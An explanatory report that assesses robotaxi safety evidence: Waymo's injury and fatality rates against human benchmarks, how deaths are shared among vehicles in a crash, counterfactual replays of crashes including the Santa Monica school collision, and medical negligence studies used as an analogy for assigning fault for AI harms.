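Comparing the human injury rates, all per million miles, shows how much each correction contributes. The second column is IIHS's rate divided by 0.68 to include unreported crashes.

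| City | IIHS human rate | With unreported crashes | Waymo's human benchmark | Waymo's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, unreported crashes explain nearly all of the gap between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high as the other after the same correction. Some of that difference must be real, since driving in central San Francisco differs from driving across the whole region. But the size of the adjustment matters, because more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers are in San Francisco.

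Comparing Waymo's own injury count, including all its minor injuries, with IIHS's uncorrected human rates is a deliberately harsh test. At those rates, human drivers would have had about 373 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage in the four cities that both cover. Waymo had about 175, or 53% fewer. Allowing for unreported crashes raises the reduction to 68%. The exact percentage is open to argument, but Waymo has fewer injury crashes under any reasonable choice among these benchmarks.

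Critics also ask which humans belong in the benchmark. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a robotaxi could beat it and still drive worse than a sober person paying attention. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. The average driver is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, while a careful driver is a better guide to how well a car ought to drive. But nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so a crash rate for careful drivers is hard to calculate.

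Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. A report by Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. City Journal disputes the comparison but notes that the report largely accepts that robotaxis are safer than typical drivers. Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, says the finding is wrong.

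The comparison is sensible because robotaxis compete directly with taxi drivers. But Waymo has no passenger service in New York, so a difference could come from the cities and not the drivers. The definition of "serious" could matter even more. In their SGO reports, companies described two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study as serious, a rate of 4 per 100 million miles. Waymo's later count, which includes only crashes in which police reported an incapacitating injury or a death, comes to 1.1 per 100 million miles. Anyone comparing the SGO label for Waymo with police labels for taxi drivers could find rates that differ severalfold because of the definitions alone.

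### Mileage, empty cars and missing companies

Both comparisons depend on mileage that Waymo supplies. If the company overstated it, its crash rate would look too low, but a small error would not change the conclusion. Human drivers would have 64 crashes in about 16 million miles, so Waymo's record would be no better than theirs only if it had reported more than three times its true mileage. IIHS wants mileage reporting to be required, which would remove the doubt.

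Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Of the 64 Waymos in reportable crashes, 31 had nobody inside. A human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt, so Waymo would have fewer injuries even if it crashed just as often. In the IIHS sample, 81% of crashes involving empty Waymos caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied ones.

If the empty cars had carried people and their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of the occupied cars, the number of crashes with a known or possible injury would rise from 21 to about 29. Waymo's advantage on that measure would shrink from 75% to 66%. Waymo adds that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. Empty cars can therefore explain only a small part of the difference. Whether to correct for them depends on whether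 the question is about public harm or driving ability, because having fewer people in danger benefits the public but is not evidence of better driving.

None of this is much evidence about other companies. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts nearly all the important details of its crashes, including what happened. The Chinese service Apollo Go had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver by February 2026, but China's government publishes no crash data. In April, Apollo Go's cars apparently shut down all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

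A company with a bad record has less reason to publish its mileage than one with a good record. The published results may therefore make robotaxis in general look safer than they are. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 38 of them in 2023, but the researchers could not calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage. An evaluator should treat a company that publishes no mileage as untested, and should not assume that Waymo's results apply to it.

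### When the alternative is a train or a safer street

Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that even if the technology proves less dangerous than people, there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. At a conference reported by Streetsblog NYC (2026), he warned that robotaxis could lead people to take extra car trips or use public transport less. Total crashes could then rise even if crashes per mile fell.

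*We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply published in The Argument, says that Waymos reduce the risk of serious crashes by 80% to 90%. The evidence supports a reduction of about that size for Waymo on the streets where it operates. But the reply is about replacing human drivers, so it doesn't address Zipper's point about trips that add miles no human would have driven.

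Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. That is the wrong threshold. Let W be the fleet's mileage, h the human crash rate, q the fleet's crash rate as a fraction of the human one, and s the share of its miles that replace human driving. If the other miles replace nothing dangerous, then

change in crashes = W × h × (q − s).

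Crashes fall if s, the share of the fleet's miles that replace human driving, is greater than q, the fleet's crash rate divided by the human rate, whatever happens to total driving. Waymo's 82% reduction makes q 0.18, so the fleet reduces injury crashes if more than 18% of its miles replace human ones. In the harsh test, which uses IIHS's uncorrected human rates, that threshold rises to 47%.

A robotaxi that mostly replaces taxis and private cars should pass this test easily. Its empty miles between fares need not count heavily against it, because human taxi drivers also drive without passengers. The formula leaves out some effects, such as extra traffic making other people's driving more dangerous. Where many passengers would otherwise have taken public transport, an evaluator should compare harm per passenger-mile. The Next Mile's *Are Self-Driving Cars Safer than Public Transit?* found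 that Waymo is still safer than human drivers by this measure, especially for serious incidents, but by a smaller margin.

Zipper's case for other safety measures needs different evidence, namely how many injuries each option would prevent for the same money or street space. Waymo replies that cities do not have to choose, because private investors pay for robotaxis and because lower speed limits would make its cars safer too. This is fair as long as robotaxis do not take money or road space that a city would otherwise have given to safer streets. If they do, a low crash rate does not show whether other measures would have prevented more injuries.

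### What the record on deaths can show

People often treat a record with no deaths as proof of safety. Probability theory shows how much such a record can prove. If events happen independently at an average rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n miles without an event, the rate could still be as high as

3 / n

at 95% confidence. For 271.3 million miles, the limit is about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

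Waymo cannot use this limit for deaths, because its cars have been in fatal crashes. Westword counted three by late August 2026, none of which people considered the Waymo's fault:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a driver hit an empty Waymo that was standing in traffic. Seven vehicles were in the crash.
- In Tempe on 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning. Less than a second later another driver hit him and fled, according to Waymo's account in Boing Boing (2025).
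- In Dallas on 7 August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him against an empty Waymo, as Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*, reported.

The count may have grown since. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 in which an oncoming car hit a stopped Waymo. Three people went to hospital, and local reporters said the oncoming car's driver was in critical condition.

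Two of the three deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles for each driver. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo's lower count is encouraging, but the 95% range for its rate runs from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

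When the count really is zero, the usefulness of the upper limit on the rate depends on how many events were expected. Waymo had no crashes with a serious injury or death in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles. Its rate there could still be as high as 4.5 per 100 million miles, but the human benchmark is 15, so the record supports a reduction of at least 70%. IIHS also found no fatal crashes in the 50 million Waymo miles it studied. Human drivers would have had only about one on average over that distance, and none about a third of the time, so the absence of fatal crashes is very weak evidence of a lower rate.

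The same arithmetic applies to the claim that Waymo has never been at fault in a fatal crash. Waymo has not been found at fault in one over 271.3 million miles, but even if no later finding changes that, its at-fault rate could be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles. If human drivers are at fault in half of the fatal crashes they are in, their rate is also about 1.1. In that case, a perfect record over this distance would only just rule out an at-fault rate as high as that of human drivers.

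### Sharing one death among several vehicles

Most fatal crashes with a robotaxi also involve other vehicles, so an evaluator has to decide how much of each death to assign to the robotaxi fleet. Koopman divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash, regardless of who was to blame. A death in a three-vehicle crash therefore counts as a third of a death for each vehicle's fleet.

If every fleet follows this rule, the shares add up to the number of people who died, and each fleet's total divided by its miles gives a death rate that can be compared with the national one. If each fleet counted the whole death, the three fleets would report three deaths when one person had died. If only the fleet whose vehicle was at fault counted it, a death for which nobody was at fault would not be counted at all.

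When Koopman wrote, Waymo's total was 0.47, with 0.33 from Tempe and 0.14 from San Francisco. He thought this was roughly similar to a human driver's 0.63 to 0.7 over 100 million miles, though he stressed how little data there was. But 0.63 is the probability of at least one fatal crash when the average is one. The expected number of deaths would be 1 or slightly more, so Waymo's record was better than Koopman's comparison implied, though two crashes are too few to rely on.

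A reader of Koopman's article objected that even a perfect driver would be involved in fatal crashes, because other people would still crash into them. The reader took the US rate as 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, put a perfect driver's rate at about half that, or 0.6, and concluded that Waymo was closer to a perfect driver than to an average one.

A share of a death is not a criticism of the driver, as the objection holds, but this doesn't make the count unfair, because human drivers are also assigned shares when others hit them. The figure of one half is also doubtful, because a driver who never started a conflict would have hardly any single-vehicle crashes, and one who was also good at avoiding crashes caused by other people's mistakes would do even better.

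Waymo prefers to count each vehicle in a serious crash as one, whether the driver is Waymo's system or a human. It objects that Koopman's equal shares give more weight to crashes with fewer vehicles. They do, because the shares must add up to the number of deaths. Waymo's method is better for comparing how often two groups of drivers are in serious crashes, while Koopman's is better for adding up deaths across a road system. Either method works if the evaluator applies it to both groups in the same way.

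The Dallas death shows how much the choice can matter while numbers are small. *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault* (Templeton, 2026) gives the fullest account, based on statements from the police and Waymo. The pedestrian was crossing outside a crosswalk. The SUV hit him at 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and threw him about 30 feet into the oncoming lane. The Waymo had already detected him stepping into the road and had slowed from 24 to 5 mph when he struck its left rear side. Police said nobody was at fault.

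| Crash | Vehicles | Each Waymo counts as one | Equal shares | Waymo at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 7 | 1 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Tempe | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Dallas | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 0.98 | 0 |

Under equal shares, the Dallas crash adds more to Waymo's total than the other two crashes together, although the Waymo may have contributed almost nothing to the man's death. Templeton, a former adviser to the company, thinks the contact at 5 mph was very unlikely to have been the main source of the fatal injuries. If the man had landed a few feet short of the car, Waymo's share would have been zero. Chance differences like this would tend to even out between fleets over hundreds of deaths, but they dominate a total based on only three.

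A fault count does worse in this case because it assigns the death to neither the SUV's driver nor the Waymo. Assigning equal shares at least counts the death, but it does not measure how much each vehicle contributed to it. Measuring that would require medical evidence about which impact killed him and a reconstruction of what each vehicle could have done differently.

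## Replaying a crash with a different driver

Engineers use counterfactual simulation to investigate whether a better driver would have prevented a particular crash. Crash rates, which compare a fleet with human drivers over millions of miles, cannot show this. The engineers reconstruct the crash on a computer, replace one of the drivers and run the scene again. The replacement can be the automated driving system or a reference driver model, which is a simulated careful human driver.

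The result depends on when the new driver takes over. If they take over as the danger becomes visible, the replay tests only their reactions. Starting half a minute earlier also tests whether they would have slowed down beforehand. People who disagree about whether a crash was avoidable often start the replay at different moments.

### How a replay works

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, tested how Waymo's software would have handled fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, where the company ran its taxi service. They worked in five steps:

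1. Reconstruct the scene. An outside engineering firm worked out each vehicle's path and speed from police reports, photographs, witness statements and any data the cars had recorded. The firm did not know that Waymo would use its work.
2. Decide who was the initiator and who was the responder. Scanlon and colleagues stress that these roles do not assign fault or right of way.
3. Replace one driver with the software. It starts so far back that its sensors cannot yet detect the other vehicle, and its timing ensures that the two would collide if neither reacted.
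4. Run the scene. The other vehicle follows its original course and makes no attempt to avoid a crash.
5. Compare the outcomes: whether the vehicles still collide, how fast, and how likely a serious injury is.

The timing in the third step matters because the software drives differently from the person it replaces. If the original driver was going 20 mph over the speed limit, a car that obeyed the limit would reach the junction later, and the two vehicles might miss each other by luck. Adjusting the start prevents this, so a slower car still gets credit for having more time to react, but not for reaching the junction at a different time.

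An unresponsive driver in the other car usually makes the test harder, since real drivers often brake before a collision. But the replay then cannot show how people would have reacted to the software's behaviour, so it reveals little about crashes the software provokes.

### Waymo's replays of fatal crashes in Arizona

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. Scanlon and colleagues left out crashes with missing records and those on roads that had changed or had speed limits above 45 mph. They also left out road users a Waymo could not replace, such as motorcyclists. That left 72 crashes, in which the software could replace 52 initiators and 39 responders.

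| Type of crash | Initiators replaced | Responders replaced | Responder crashes avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rear-end | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 52 | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The software avoided all 52 crashes when it replaced the initiator. This was largely to be expected, because the original drivers had run red lights, drifted off the road or turned in front of oncoming cars, and software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane will not repeat those mistakes. The result does not measure how often the software would make mistakes of its own, such as stopping on a freeway. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated system may fail in different ways from a person.

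The responder results are more informative. The software avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In one of the less severe crashes, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind, and a driver in front could have done little about it.

The 82% covers only crashes that a human had failed to avoid, so it does not mean that the software would avoid 82% of the conflicts that other people start. A different human might have avoided many of these crashes too. The sample also leaves out the conflicts that human drivers handled successfully, a few of which the software might have handled badly. An evaluator could check for this by replaying near misses as well as crashes.

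The reconstructions also left out most of the surrounding traffic, including vehicles that might have blocked the software's view. In the responder role, the software avoided all ten crashes with pedestrians, but this provides little evidence of how it would handle a child who runs out from behind an SUV. The study used Waymo's software from February 2021, so it doesn't measure how the company's current cars perform.

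In 20 of the 32 responder crashes that the software avoided, it acted early enough that it did not need to swerve sharply or brake harder than 0.5 g. For instance, it slowed when another car looked likely to turn across its path.

### A simulated driver who never looks away

Doing better than drivers who crashed is a low standard, since some of them may have been drunk, tired or distracted. In 2022 Waymo introduced a more demanding comparison, a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict (NIEON). Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* says that no human driver is that consistently attentive.

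NIEON estimates when this driver would brake or swerve. The clock starts when events first contradict what the driver expected, for example when a car that should be waiting begins to pull out. If the danger becomes obvious quickly, the driver responds quickly. If it builds gradually, the response takes longer. The model fits a straight line to data from attentive human drivers:

response time = α + β × ramp-up time

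The ramp-up time is how long the evidence of danger takes to build. Lowering α makes the simulated driver react faster. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares this to choosing a different percentile of human drivers, and explains that Waymo uses the model to set a pass mark for its software in the responder role. The reaction speed of the "attentive human" is therefore partly a choice, and an evaluator should ask to see results for more than one value of α.

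Waymo simulated NIEON in the Arizona crashes where Waymo's software, as the responder, had faced an emergency. NIEON avoided 62.5% of them and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

These percentages fit the 2021 results if Waymo used 16 crashes: the 12 that its software avoided with urgent braking or steering and the four it made less severe. In that case, the software avoided 12 crashes and NIEON avoided 10. Matching a driver who never looks away is a good result, but a difference of two crashes is weak evidence that the software is better. The comparison also leaves out the 20 crashes that the software avoided by acting early, so it mainly measures how the two drivers handle emergencies.

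### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The empty car turned left and drove north at 17 mph while five cars queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth car and ran across the road, passing between that car and the SUV in front of it. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

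Waymo says its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* adds that, according to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo did not name the model, but it was probably NIEON, because the company had not yet published NIEON's successor. The Robot Report noted that the figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

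A simple calculation shows how much faster Waymo's reaction would have had to be. Suppose that both drivers approach at 17 mph (7.60 m/s) and brake at 0.8 g (7.85 m/s²). To slow to 6 mph (2.68 m/s), the Waymo needs

(7.60² − 2.68²) / (2 × 7.85) = 3.22 m.

To slow to 14 mph (6.26 m/s), the human needs

(7.60² − 6.26²) / (2 × 7.85) = 1.18 m.

The human therefore starts braking 2.04 m closer to the child. At 7.60 m/s, a car covers that distance in 0.27 seconds, so the whole difference between 6 and 14 mph comes from a delay of about a quarter of a second. If the cars braked at 0.6 g, the delay would be 0.36 seconds, and at 1 g it would be 0.21 seconds.

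A delay of that size is plausible, since a human has to move a foot to the brake pedal. The delay matters because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6. But the 14 mph figure depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. The impact speed would have been about 12 mph if the simulated human had reacted a tenth of a second sooner, and about 16 mph if a tenth of a second later.

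The same method can show how a different approach speed would have changed the outcome. At 10 mph (4.47 m/s), a car braking at 0.8 g stops in 1.27 m. The Waymo had 3.22 m left when it began to brake, so at that speed, with the same reaction, it would have stopped almost 2 m short of the child.

| Approach speed | With Waymo's reaction | With the attentive human's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits at 19 mph | Hits at 25 mph |
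| 17 mph | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.4 m short | Hits at 11 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops 1.9 m short | Stops 0.7 m short |

These figures assume that the child appeared when the car was at the same place on the road and that the Waymo braked the instant she did. Any delay before braking would give the slower cars more room to spare and make the impacts at 25 mph worse. A slower car might also have arrived after she had crossed, since she had nearly cleared the Waymo's path when it hit her.

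In this crash, slowing down beforehand would have helped more than reacting faster. Approaching at 17 mph, Waymo's car did not avoid contact despite its quick reaction. At 15 mph, the same reaction would have been just enough to avoid contact, and at 10 mph, even the slower human reaction would have been enough.

That speed, 15 mph, was also the limit in the school zone the car had just left. The crash happened about 40 feet past the end of that zone, in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. This is possible, but the published facts do not establish it. The car could have left the slower zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently, at about 0.1 g, to 17 mph. Its recorded speed at the boundary would show whether it was speeding when it left the slower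 zone.

Whether the car was speeding could affect a finding of legal fault. But a child is no less likely to run into the road just past the speed limit sign than just before it, so a careful driver would have had much the same reason to go slowly on both sides.

### When the comparison should start

Waymo's comparison begins when the child appears, with both drivers already travelling at 17 mph. Koopman would start it earlier, when a careful driver would have noticed the school drop-off and slowed down. He told Axios in *Robot vs. human* that such a driver might have taken another route. He says models like NIEON are useful for testing reactions but do not measure whether a driver took enough care before the danger became visible.

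Koopman makes the same objection about a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door six days before the Santa Monica crash. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but a driver who had just seen someone park on a busy shopping street might have expected the door to open and so slowed down or moved over.

The Waymo in Santa Monica had plenty of warning. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The Waymo had also just dropped someone off at the school. Waymo's Arizona results also support starting the replay earlier, because when its software avoided a crash as responder, it usually did so without an emergency manoeuvre. Comparing only reactions leaves out the ability to avoid a crash before it becomes an emergency, which Waymo presents as one of its software's strengths.

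The main argument for Waymo is that many people would have driven faster. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymos follow the speed limit, unlike many humans in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. The table supports this, since an attentive human driving at the 25 mph limit would have hit the child at about 25 mph. If most drivers pass the school at 20 to 25 mph, Waymo's comparison understates its advantage over them, because it assumes the human was also driving at 17 mph.

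A car that slowed to 10 mph near every school at every hour would delay traffic for little benefit, though hindsight can make that speed seem an obvious choice here. Koopman has to justify the lower speed using what was visible before she appeared. That included a crowded street at drop-off time, so his argument does not depend on knowing how the crash ended.

Measuring how fast people drive past the school during drop-off could narrow the disagreement. A school surveillance camera recorded the crash, and its footage from other mornings might show those speeds. If careful drivers commonly slow to about 10 mph, the human in Waymo's comparison was going too fast. If hardly anyone does, Koopman's standard describes how people should drive there rather than how they do, though it may still be right for a robotaxi.

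Waymo and Koopman could both be right about this crash. The software may have reacted faster than an attentive human would have, and a careful human might still have avoided hitting the child. An evaluator should run the replay from both starting points and report both results.

NHTSA's investigation is closer to Koopman's approach. On 28 January the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" near the school. The agency said it would examine how the software is meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, whether it obeys speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact.

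NHTSA then asked Waymo how its cars detect school zones and groups of children, and what simulations it had run. It also requested video starting 30 seconds before contact. At 17 mph a car covers more than 200 m in that time, so the video should show much of the approach as well as the moment the child appeared. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the spaces for the answers are blank.

The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary facts on 3 March. Its account differs from NHTSA's in one respect. NHTSA says the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes a queue of cars at a stop sign. A driver might expect children to get out in either situation, but investigators need to know which layout is correct to work out when the child first became visible.

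Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, described in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### Whether Waymo's newer model answers the objection

In June 2026 Waymo introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD (Reference Driver). NIEON focuses on when a human would react, while ReD also simulates how the driver chooses between braking and swerving, and how that choice changes as events unfold. Waymo says ReD represents a careful and competent driver and can model "proactive avoidance", in which the driver anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict. With a model that did this well, the Santa Monica replay could start before the child appeared.

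*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind ReD. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. The simulated driver prefers to make progress, stay in lane, avoid harsh braking and, above all, avoid collisions.

The driver repeatedly predicts several ways another vehicle might move, at first favouring those that follow the traffic rules. If the current plan starts to look bad, evidence against it builds up, and the driver looks for a new plan once that evidence reaches a threshold. The model limits how many plans the driver can consider, because people under time pressure cannot consider every option.

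In one example, the driver is traveling at 15 m/s (34 mph), 1.5 seconds behind another car, when that car brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds to decide that the current plan will not work, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three kinds of conflict:

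| Conflict | Human evidence | How the model compared |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes suddenly | Earlier studies of braking | Similar response times and braking |
| An oncoming car enters the driver's lane | 21 or 22 people in each of three simulator tests | Similar escapes and collisions, but some steering came later |
| A car turns right into the driver's path without yielding | 26 people in each of two simulator tests | Median response times mostly within 0.2 seconds |

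The third comparison is the strongest evidence for the model, because the researchers had not adjusted it to fit those results. An error of 0.2 seconds is small for a model of human behaviour, but it is nearly as large as the 0.27-second delay behind Waymo's figures for Santa Monica. Even ReD might therefore not give a precise impact speed for a crash like that one.

These tests do not show that ReD can resolve Koopman's objection, because all three involve another vehicle and none involves a hidden pedestrian. Schumann and colleagues say the model still needs a way to represent how well people notice sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street, and further work on road users hidden behind objects.

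An earlier model that ReD builds on comes closer. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023) simulates a driver approaching a parked bus that might hide a pedestrian. The driver slows down, moves left within the lane to see past the bus sooner, and speeds up again if nobody is there. This is the kind of caution Koopman has in mind, and the simulation shows that active inference can represent it. The published tests do not address whether ReD would slow by the right amount at a school drop-off.

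A simulated driver can also resemble ordinary drivers without being careful. In one version of the test with an oncoming car, most of the people crashed, and the simulated driver crashed in 82.3% of runs, according to a preprint of the paper by Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025). When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6% of runs. Reproducing human crashes makes ReD a better model of people, but it could also make the benchmark easier for a company's software to beat.

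*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2023 survey, separates the two parts of "careful and competent". A careful driver notices risks in time, and a competent one handles a critical situation well. The published tests of ReD mostly cover what drivers do after a conflict has begun, so they are better evidence about competence than about care. According to the survey, an excessively careful reference driver would also make a car too conservative to be useful.

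ReD's initial assumption that others will follow the rules could matter a lot near a school. When Schumann and colleagues removed that assumption, the simulated driver reacted sooner and avoided nearly every crash in the intersection test, but became unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic. A careful driver might trust an adult in a car to yield but not a 9-year-old to stay on the pavement. Someone has to decide how much less the simulated driver should trust the child, and that decision would strongly affect its approach speed.

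Waymo could test ReD on this crash by starting the replay when the car dropped off its passenger. It would need to publish ReD's speed before the child appeared, the assumptions behind that speed, and evidence that careful people drive past schools in a similar way. If ReD slowed to 10 mph, Waymo's car would have approached too fast by the company's own benchmark. If ReD stayed at 17 mph, Koopman could examine whether ReD's assumptions about children were reasonable.

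Outside researchers could run the test too, because Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use. Their involvement would be valuable, since four of the seven people who wrote the ReD paper work at Waymo. But outside researchers would need the car's recordings from before the child came into view to reproduce the scene accurately.

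## Fault and harm when the AI system is not a vehicle

Few AI systems leave records as detailed as a driverless car's. A chatbot company may never learn that a user was harmed, and when a medical tool gives advice, a doctor formally makes the decision. Legal fault is even less informative about safety in these cases, because most harms are never brought to anyone who could assign fault, and when one is, a human is often the easiest party to blame.

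### What medicine learned by measuring injury and negligence separately

Hospitals faced this problem long before AI. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991), part of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, describes a review of 30,121 patient records from 51 New York hospitals for 1984. Nurses and records analysts screened the files, and two doctors independently read each one that showed signs of a problem. The doctors first judged whether medical care, rather than the illness, had caused an injury that prolonged the stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. They then judged separately whether the care fell below the standard expected of local doctors.

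A bad reaction to a drug would count as an injury without negligence if the patient had never taken the drug before, and as an injury caused by negligence if the patient had a known sensitivity to it. The table shows the estimates for the whole state.

| | Injuries from medical care | Deaths at least partly due to them |
|---|---|---|
| With negligence | 27,179 | 6,895 |
| Without negligence | 71,430 | 6,556 |
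| Total | 98,609 | 13,451 |

Medical care injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays. Counting only negligent injuries would have left out 72% of these injuries and almost half of the resulting deaths.

A count of injuries caused by negligence omits many that hospitals could probably have prevented. In *The nature of adverse events in hospitalized patients*, Leape and Brennan (1991) identified errors in 58% of the injuries they studied but attributed only about half of those to negligence. Roughly 30% of all the injuries therefore involved an error that the reviewers did not consider negligent.

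The reviewers also agreed more reliably about causation than about negligence. When a second team reread records from two hospitals, its judgements matched the first team's 89% of the time on whether care had caused an injury and 93% of the time on negligence. But negligence was so rare that two teams answering "no" nearly every time would have agreed about 91% of the time by chance. The kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for causation and 0.24 for negligence.

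Very few of the negligently injured patients made a claim. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) matched the hospital records with the state's malpractice claims. Of 280 patients with negligent injuries, 8 had filed a claim. The rate was 1.53% after adjusting for how the study sampled patients. At that rate, a hospital that negligently injured 50 patients in a year would have a 46% chance of receiving no claims from them.

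The statewide ratio of one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries overstates how often negligent injuries led to claims, because most claims came from patients whose care the reviewers did not consider negligent. According to *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, a critique by the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, the reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims. A hospital's claims record therefore missed nearly all of the negligence and included many cases that involved none.

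These figures are four decades old, and claim rates may have changed. The method is still useful for AI because the researchers took a random sample of patients instead of waiting for complaints. Its main limitation is that medical records seldom show negligence that hurts nobody, just as crash reports leave out the times a robotaxi illegally passes a school bus.

### When the clinician takes the blame for the software

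Many medical AI tools recommend a diagnosis or treatment, which a clinician can accept or replace. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) warns that the clinician may absorb legal liability for the software's mistakes, as a heat sink absorbs heat. In the paper's example, a tool recommends that a diabetic patient start insulin. The doctor may not know that the tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Even so, guidance from the National Health Service in England gives the doctor the final decision and possibly the legal responsibility for it.

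Patients have practical reasons to sue the doctor rather than the developer. In England and Wales, a product liability claim against the developer requires proof of a defect, which is expensive to find in opaque software. The law may not treat software supplied without hardware as a product. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the hospital has to pay if it succeeds. The developer's contract may also stop the doctor from recovering a share of the cost. A tool could therefore have a clean legal record for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

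*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that this gives developers no reason to improve their systems beyond what profit requires. Profit may still be a strong incentive, since hospitals can refuse to buy a bad tool and, as Lawton and colleagues point out, clinicians can switch it off. But hospitals and clinicians first have to notice that the tool is bad, and a record of legal fault will not help them do that.

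*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes legal and causal responsibility from role responsibility, the duties that come with a job. In the insulin example, making the decision is part of the doctor's role, even if a wrong recommendation from the software contributed to the harm.

Some clinicians worry about liability whether they follow the software or overrule it. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected doctors to take the blame for trusting software that turned out to be wrong. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the tool.

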